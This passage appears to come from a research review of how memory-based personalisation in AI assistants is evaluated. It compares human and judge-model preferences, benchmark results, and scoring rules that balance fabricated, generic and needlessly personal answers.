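|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

With 821 judgments in total, the small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The last row gives clearer evidence that pushing a model to personalise makes its answers less popular.

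The middle row shows an even split overall, but the results differ widely between models. Under that instruction, people preferred the answer with memory more often for Claude Opus 5 (48.1% against 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% against 34.9%), but much less often for Gemini 3.1 Pro (30.7% against 59.5%). Whether memory helps may depend mainly on how well a model uses it.

These questions were atypical. For each person, a language model ranked about 100 pairs of answers and chose the 15 in which memory had made the most substantial difference. Unlike OP-Bench, which kept only questions where memory had made the reply worse, this screening didn't favour either answer.

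Judge models again favoured personalised answers more than users did. On 291 pairs where users had a strong preference, the users chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and Skywork, a model trained to predict human preferences, chose it 81% of the time. Skywork's bias reversed when the researchers removed the memories from its input. A judge needs the user's history to detect fabrications, but seeing that history may bias the judge towards answers that mention it.

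### How far training closed the gap

Zhang and colleagues used their annotators' judgments to train models for each step. For extraction, they trained a small classifier to flag unsupported details, which the original model then revised. In a trial with 250 details, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

Training also made the small model Qwen3-4B better at selecting relevant details. The share of its selected details that most annotators considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%. The share of relevant details it missed also rose, from 6% to about a third, but it performed better overall than any untrained model tested.

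The final step was much harder. The researchers trained several reward models to predict people's ratings of answers, but the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, no better than the best judges in the table above.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports more success with a reward model that compares two answers on features such as length, the number of headings and the relevance of the memories, and learns from users' choices how much weight to give each. The model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a judge and 55% for always choosing the answer without memory. There may be little room for improvement, because when ten participants repeated the task three days later, they kept their strong preferences only 73.9% of the time.

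Headings and length carried the most weight, which means much of this success came from learning how people like answers to look. Accuracy was 62.5% with only the features related to memory. Those features still suggest that people care about fabrication, since users tended to prefer answers whose assumptions about them were supported by their memories and to reject answers that assumed too much.

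The two results aren't directly comparable. Predicting which of two answers a user strongly prefers is easier than predicting a rating on a five-point scale, especially when the scale includes weak preferences and ties.

### What interviews found in personalised research reports

Balepur and colleagues studied longer answers. Their system, MyScholarQA, writes reports on scientific questions. It infers a researcher's profile from a few papers, proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a certain method, and carries out the ones the researcher approves.

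The team first tested the system with synthetic users and judge models, and it did well. They then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while the scientists used it. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, proposals and parts of reports that they judged. The table lists the most common complaints about the rest, each as a percentage of all complaints about that kind of output.

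| Output | Complaint | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Wrong terms or details for the user's field | 27.6 |
| Profile | Overclaims, by applying something from some papers to all of the user's work | 17.9 |
| Profile | States a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8 |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2 |
| Proposal | Too narrow | 43.8 |
| Proposal | Strays from the question | 23.6 |
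| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0 |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3 |
| Report | Ignores part of an approved proposal | 22.8 |

The automatic tests could miss overclaiming because they checked whether the cited papers contradicted a statement and whether each paper supported some part of it. A statement that was true of only one paper could pass both checks. Vague content could also pass the tests, since a report can cite its sources accurately and cover the right topics without giving enough detail to help an expert.

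Balepur and colleagues say that their automatic tests couldn't detect any of these nine problems, but that claim seems too strong. One test measured whether reports followed the approved proposals. In another, personalised proposals conflicted with the user's question more often than generic ones did. These tests probably detected some of the same faults, though they couldn't measure how much users minded them.

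The team also asked four judge models to predict which outputs the participants had disliked. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always predicted "liked" would have been right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that.

Users objected to vague reports, but also to false claims about themselves and to proposals that narrowed a report too much. These complaints support penalties for both kinds of failure. The interviews didn't include generic reports for comparison, so the 73% figure doesn't show that personalisation made users more satisfied.

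In an earlier pilot, all five participants preferred personalised reports to generic ones. This is the clearest evidence here for personalisation, but the sample was tiny, and the participants had edited their profiles and chosen how the system should tailor their reports. When the system only proposed changes, they liked the generic and personalised proposals about equally.

### Why HiCUPID reports close agreement

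*Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants* (Mok, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the evidence that judge models overrate personalisation. Mok and colleagues report that GPT-4o and a smaller Llama model trained to imitate its verdicts both closely match human preferences when judging answers on their benchmark, HiCUPID. The benchmark's 1,500 synthetic users each have 25 preferences or experiences, five profile facts such as age and occupation, and ten scheduled events. For most questions, GPT-4o compares a model's answer with a personalised reference answer.

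The test used 100 questions, with answers from four models and ten human raters per model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model's answer beat the reference, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Human raters | GPT-4o | Llama evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.6 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.3 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

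People and the automated evaluators agreed that the reference answers were usually better, but they ranked different models first. The evaluators also found larger differences between the models than people did. Mok and colleagues give no figure for how often people and the evaluators agreed on individual questions, and similar averages don't show that they did. They report substantial agreement between GPT-4o and the Llama evaluator, but this shows only that the Llama evaluator resembles GPT-4o, which it copies.

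The wording of the task probably explains much of the apparent agreement. Mok and colleagues told both the human raters and GPT-4o to judge answers on logical validity and on how well the answers considered the user's characteristics. So even a rater who personally preferred a generic answer had a reason to choose the personalised one.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) illustrates how much shared criteria can help a judge model agree with human raters. Both applied personalised criteria to 2,830 pairs of answers, and they favoured the same answer in 97.5% of them. The pairs were also easy to tell apart, as people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. Like PrefEval's check of its judge, this agreement shows that a judge can apply the criteria, but users may still want something the criteria don't capture.

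HiCUPID's reference answers also tend to contain the signs of personalisation that some judges overrate, because their writing instructions required explicitly mentioning the user's characteristics. When one user asks what defines surrealism, the reference answer begins "As a fan of Salvador Dalí" and then mentions dreamlike imagery and unexpected juxtapositions, which would be part of almost any definition. Many of HiCUPID's human raters noted that people might prefer general answers to over-personalised ones.

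### What the differences between studies leave unexplained

The studies also differ in their data. HiCUPID's questions relate to preferences that the researchers gave to synthetic users, so a personal detail is nearly always relevant to the answer. Zhang and colleagues paired real users with general questions that those users hadn't asked, so even a relevant detail might improve the answer only slightly.

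The choice of raters can't fully explain the lack of a clear preference. Annotators in the WildChat study may have had weaker preferences because they were judging on behalf of a stranger, but ChatGPT users who judged answers to their own questions had no clear overall preference either. Irrelevant details can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues gave their models only details that most annotators considered relevant.

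It is also unclear why the five pilot users of MyScholarQA were unanimous. They may have valued control over the personalisation, or tailoring may matter more in a long technical report than in a short chat reply. An experiment could test this by giving ChatGPT users the same control over which memories the model uses.

None of these studies reports preferences separately for settled, silent and irrelevant items. People might strongly prefer personalised answers on settled items and dislike them on irrelevant ones, which could produce an average close to neutral. If so, a penalty on generic answers would match users' preferences on settled items but would be wrong for the test as a whole.

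## Scoring designs that check for both failures

A test that checks for both generic and fabricated answers has to reward different behaviour on different questions. Several benchmarks already contain parts of such a design.

### Labelling each question

Test writers first need to label each item as settled, silent or irrelevant. *iPrefBench* labels every missing detail in a request separately. If a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations settle which restaurant to book, but the history doesn't give the time or the number of guests. A single label wouldn't fit this request, because the restaurant is settled and the other two details are silent.

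Human experts checked the label of each missing detail. If the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, they edited the history to make it clearer. For details that the agent could learn only by asking, they tried to choose values that differed from the app's defaults, so that it couldn't succeed by leaving the defaults in place.

Items with an irrelevant preference are the hardest to label. Feng and colleagues had annotators check more than 1,000 items from their benchmark, RPEval, and the annotators initially agreed on about 92%. People who answered the finished questions without seeing the labels matched them on 98% of items where a preference should determine the answer, but on only 86% of those where it should be ignored. When a question came with several preferences, they matched all the labels only 73% of the time.

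Feng and colleagues concede that there is no perfectly objective standard for these labels. Test writers can drop the items that people disagree on, but this leaves out borderline cases that a real assistant will often face.

### Defining a good answer for each label

The table gives one reasonable set of rules.

| Item | Good answer | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Specific and consistent with the history | Generic advice, a fabrication, or a question the history already answers |
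| Silent, asks for advice | Generic advice or a short, useful question | A fabricated preference |
| Silent, asks for a fact about the user | Abstention, as on LongMemEval's unanswerable questions | An invented fact |
| Irrelevant | A plain answer | A needless personal detail |

These rules don't cover evidence that is unclear or out of date. Dey and colleagues built their benchmark for such cases and defined five strategies an assistant can follow. The table gives the full breakdown of their annotators' choices, in per cent.

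| Strategy | What the assistant does | Clear preference | Uncertain | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Acts on the preference | 90.4 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Elicit | Asks for missing information | 2.4 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Confirm | Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
| Hedge | Offers options without committing to one | 4.0 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Recalibrate | Drops the old preference and adjusts | 1.2 | 9.5 | 26.2 |

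For each column, the researchers split the strategies into acceptable and unacceptable in the way that best fitted people's choices. Only exploiting is acceptable when the preference is clear. Eliciting, confirming and hedging are acceptable when it is uncertain, and every strategy except exploiting is acceptable when it has changed. This bases the answer key on people's choices rather than the test writer's opinion, but it still marks some people's favourite reply as wrong.

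In the multiple-choice version, the model sees two replies that use acceptable strategies and two that are wrong in one of seven ways:

| Fault in the wrong option | Share of wrong options (%) |
|---|---|
| Asking something the user has already answered | 32.3 |
| Overreach, or treating an assumption about the user as known | 28.2 |
| Acting on an outdated preference | 21.9 |
| Giving practical advice when the user wants sympathy | 10.0 |
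| Replying in a style the user has rejected | 2.8 |
| Forcing in an irrelevant preference | 2.5 |
| Failing to ask about something unresolved | 2.3 |

A model that always asks will often fall for the first fault, and one that never asks will often fall for the second.

### Three rules, three winners

This example, with invented figures, shows how much the scoring rule matters. Three models take a test with 60 settled, 20 silent and 20 irrelevant items. The silent items are all requests for advice, so a generic answer to them is acceptable.

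| Items | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 settled | 48 correct, 12 fabricated | 42 correct, 3 fabricated, 15 generic | 60 generic |
| 20 silent | 16 fabricated, 4 generic | 2 fabricated, 18 generic | 20 generic |
| 20 irrelevant | 14 needlessly personal, 6 plain | 3 needlessly personal, 17 plain | 20 plain |

Three simple rules give these scores:

| What earns a point | Model A | Model B | Model C |
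|---|---|---|---|
| A correct personalised answer | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| An answer free of fabrication | 72 | 95 | 100 |
| The right behaviour for the item | 58 | 77 | 40 |

Model A scores highest if only correct personalised answers count, even though it invents something in 28 of its 100 answers. Model C, which never uses the history, scores highest on avoiding fabrication. Model B scores highest under the third rule because it usually personalises when it has the evidence and stays generic when it doesn't.

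The third rule is imperfect too, because its result depends on the mix of items. If the models behaved the same way on a test with 90 settled, 5 silent and 5 irrelevant items, Model A would score 74.5 and Model B about 72. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each type of item as well as the total.

The third rule also treats every mistake as equally bad. If each fabrication loses an extra point, the scores become 30, 72 and 40, and Model B still wins. If each loses nine extra points, Model B falls to 32 and Model C, which is always generic, wins with 40. Even then, Model B's specific answers on settled items are worth giving, since they earn 42 points and lose 27. Its two fabrications on silent items put it behind Model C.

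Since the right penalty depends on the use, a test could report the ranking at several penalties.

### Reporting each failure separately

Developers also need to know why a model lost points. A useful report would give the share of settled items answered correctly, the share of all answers containing a fabrication, and the share of irrelevant items answered with needless personal details. *PERMA* (2026) similarly instructs its judge to distinguish missing preferences, invented or outdated ones, and irrelevant noise, but in the memories a system retrieves, not in its answers. *MemArena* (2026) separates abstaining when the memory lacks an answer from respecting limits on who may see the information, because a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

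In *PRAGMA*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured how far scores for "alignment" and "grounding" can differ. They gave models histories of about 160,000 tokens from 100 simulated users, each of whom asked for four pieces of advice. A judge model scored whether the advice fitted the user's experiences (alignment) and whether it drew explicitly on evidence in the history (grounding).

On questions about past events, GPT-5-mini scored 41% for alignment without seeing any history, but zero for grounding, so generic advice was often enough to pass the alignment check. With A-MEM, a memory system, the same model scored 81% for alignment on questions about how the user had changed over time, but only 16% for grounding. Judged on alignment alone, it would have appeared to use the history well.

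An evaluation that uses a grounding score still needs a separate count of fabrications, because a generic answer and an invented one can both score zero. Like the swap test, the grounding score may also penalise a model that leaves out the jazz clubs without saying so.

The benchmark also includes users who misremember a past event and ask for advice based on the mistake. A good answer has to use the history to correct the user before giving advice. No retrieval or memory system in the main comparison exceeded 13% alignment on these questions. When the prompt warned that the user's assumption might be wrong, alignment was between 60% and 80%. Such a warning could also lead a model to contradict users who remember correctly, so a test should include both kinds of user, much as PersistBench includes a control set.

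### Stating the penalties in the prompt

Test designers who follow the open-rubric proposal have to decide how to word the penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* uses several versions. One lists the points: 1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", which implies a confidence threshold of 75%. Another replaces the points with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% sure.

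A personalisation test could adapt the first wording by telling the model, for example, that a correct answer based on the user's history earns one point, an answer with an unsupported claim about the user loses three and a generic answer earns nothing. The prompt would also need to state that a generic answer earns full marks when the history is irrelevant to the question. Otherwise, it would encourage needless personalisation.

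If a model becomes more careful after being told that wrong answers lose points, the penalty may not be the reason. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives models problems that sometimes have impossible specifications, and tells them that a wrong answer loses nine points while "cannot solve" scores zero. The paper notes that this instruction also draws attention to the option of declining. Researchers could separate the two effects by changing only the number of points and keeping the wording the same. If the model is equally cautious whether a wrong answer loses one point or nine, it is probably responding to the reminder that it can decline.

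### Credit for true but less specific answers

A model that is unsure of a detail can sometimes say something less specific that is still true. Given the ambiguous fragment about jazz, it could write, "You've mentioned jazz before, so here is one evening with live music and one without." Writing "Since you love jazz" would be a guess, and a standard itinerary would ignore the fragment.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models prefer this middle course when completing facts about the world. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs, but say only what they have grounds to believe. Someone who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born might still know that he is Australian.

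The researchers took about 4,500 facts, such as birthplaces and company headquarters, and replaced the real names with invented ones that were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. They then compared the probability each model assigned to a false specific ending, such as a named place, with the probability it assigned to true generic ones, such as "his hometown". The Pythia models they tested ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smaller models assigned higher probability to the generic endings, but the larger ones assigned higher probability to the specific endings.

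The larger models seemed to have the information they needed to answer more cautiously. A simple classifier could usually distinguish real names from invented ones using the models' internal activity, and a second could predict whether a specific or a generic ending was coming. But the models still gave specific endings for people they had no information about, and their preference for these endings grew with more background in the prompt. This is a concern for personalised models, which often receive a lot of background that doesn't answer the question.

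The Pythia models date from 2023 and were not trained as assistants, so the results may not apply to current chatbots. The comparison may also favour specific endings, because the probability of a generic idea is split among the many ways of wording it.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a method for making models less specific when they are unsure. The model splits its answer into separate claims and rates its confidence in each. For each doubtful claim, it writes a series of less specific versions, such as replacing an exact date of birth with the month and year, then the year alone. It rewrites the answer using the most specific version it is confident enough about, or drops the claim if there is none.

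They also propose a way to measure how much information survives. If *N* is the number of people in a database and *n* is the number who fit the claim, the information in the claim is

1 − log *n* / log *N*.

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so a model that gives the broader answer instead keeps about 70% of the information.

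The researchers compared this method with deleting doubtful claims, using a measure that averages the error rate over different amounts of retained information. Across five models, the method lowered this measure by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. The reduction on biographies was 36% for GPT-5.2.

The formula would need changes before it could score claims about a user, because it rewards details for being rare rather than useful. Many users have young children, but that fact may matter more to a holiday plan than an unusual hobby does.

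A fixed half point would be simpler, but it would make models more cautious. With a penalty of three points for a fabrication and none for a generic answer, a model should give a specific answer only if it is more than 75% sure of it. If the model can earn half a point for a vaguer answer it is sure of, that threshold rises to 87.5%. A model that is 80% sure of the user's preference would then score higher on average by giving the vaguer answer.

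### Credit for useful questions

A model can ask too few questions or too many, so its questions need two scores. *iPrefBench* identifies details that only the user can supply and measures how many of them the agent asks for. It also measures what share of the agent's requests obtain a new one of these details. The second score falls when the agent repeats a request or asks for something already in the history.

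By default, the agents asked for too few of the necessary details. The best of the seven, Claude Opus 5, asked for 44% of them. Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed it, while others never noticed. For example, an agent booking a trip accepted the dates the app had already filled in.

The researchers then told two agents to look for gaps and question the user before starting. All figures are percentages.

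| Agent | Asks before starting? | Necessary details requested | Requests that were useful | Tasks fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 25.7 | 60.4 | 39.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 85.0 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 21.2 | 70.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 69.0 | 60.9 | 35.4 |

Both agents completed more tasks, but they also bothered the user more. If there were 113 necessary details in total, which fits Claude Sonnet 5's percentages, its useful requests rose from 29 to 96 and its needless ones from 19 to about 130. It succeeded on 19 more of the 130 tasks and made roughly six more needless requests for each additional success.

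Whether that is worthwhile depends on the user and the task. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of four simulated users 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, including when it should act alone and how it should ask for missing information. In 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference, the user wanted one thing at work and another in private life. The users are based on television characters, so these numbers don't show how common such differences are among real people. But a test that applies the same penalty to every needless question will suit some users better than others.

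### How models handle uncertain preferences

Dey and colleagues tested whether models choose sensibly between acting, asking and hedging. Their benchmark contains 25,006 turns from conversations with 250 simulated users. The table shows the percentage of acceptable replies, averaged across eight models. For replies that models wrote without being told which strategy to use, it includes results from three scoring methods.

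| Task and scoring rule | Clear preference | Uncertain | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 90.3 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| Written, main strategy is acceptable | 83.1 | 36.9 | 47.9 |
| Written, every strategy is acceptable | 38.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Written, at least one strategy is acceptable | 90.0 | 48.1 | 55.3 |
| Written, model told which strategy to use | 96.4 | 93.1 | 94.0 |

The models' main fault was acting on an old preference regardless of the evidence. This was the main strategy in 59% of replies when the preference was uncertain and 52% when it had changed. The models could carry out the other strategies when told to, so their difficulty was choosing which one to use.

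The scoring rule matters because many replies combine strategies. A model might recommend a savoury breakfast and then ask whether the user still prefers savoury food. When the evidence for a preference is uncertain, the strictest rule fails almost every reply, since nearly all act on the preference to some extent. The most lenient rule would reward a model for recommending, asking and hedging in every reply. Dey and colleagues score the main strategy. This is a reasonable compromise, but it relies on the judge to decide which strategy is the main one.

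The multiple-choice scores may overstate the models' ability, because the wrong options rarely contain the mistakes models make most often. When the evidence was uncertain, about 40% of the faulty written replies failed to ask, but only 2.3% of the wrong options had this fault. When the preference was clear, 31% of the faulty written replies forced in an irrelevant preference, compared with only 2.5% of the wrong options.

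Prompting often made the models hedge more but did little to improve their judgement of when to be careful. Worked examples raised the share of acceptable written replies by 3.5 percentage points for uncertain preferences and 4.7 for changed ones, but lowered it by 3.4 for clear ones.

Training worked better. In four small open models, reinforcement learning that rewarded acceptable strategies and good replies raised the average share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. The researchers then added a reward that used a classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activity, which strategy the model was about to use. The reward was higher when the estimate matched the annotators' choices for that kind of evidence, and adding it raised the share to 65.5%. But the share of replies that the simulated users accepted rose only from 43.5% to 48.0%, so choosing a better strategy often wasn't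 enough to satisfy them.
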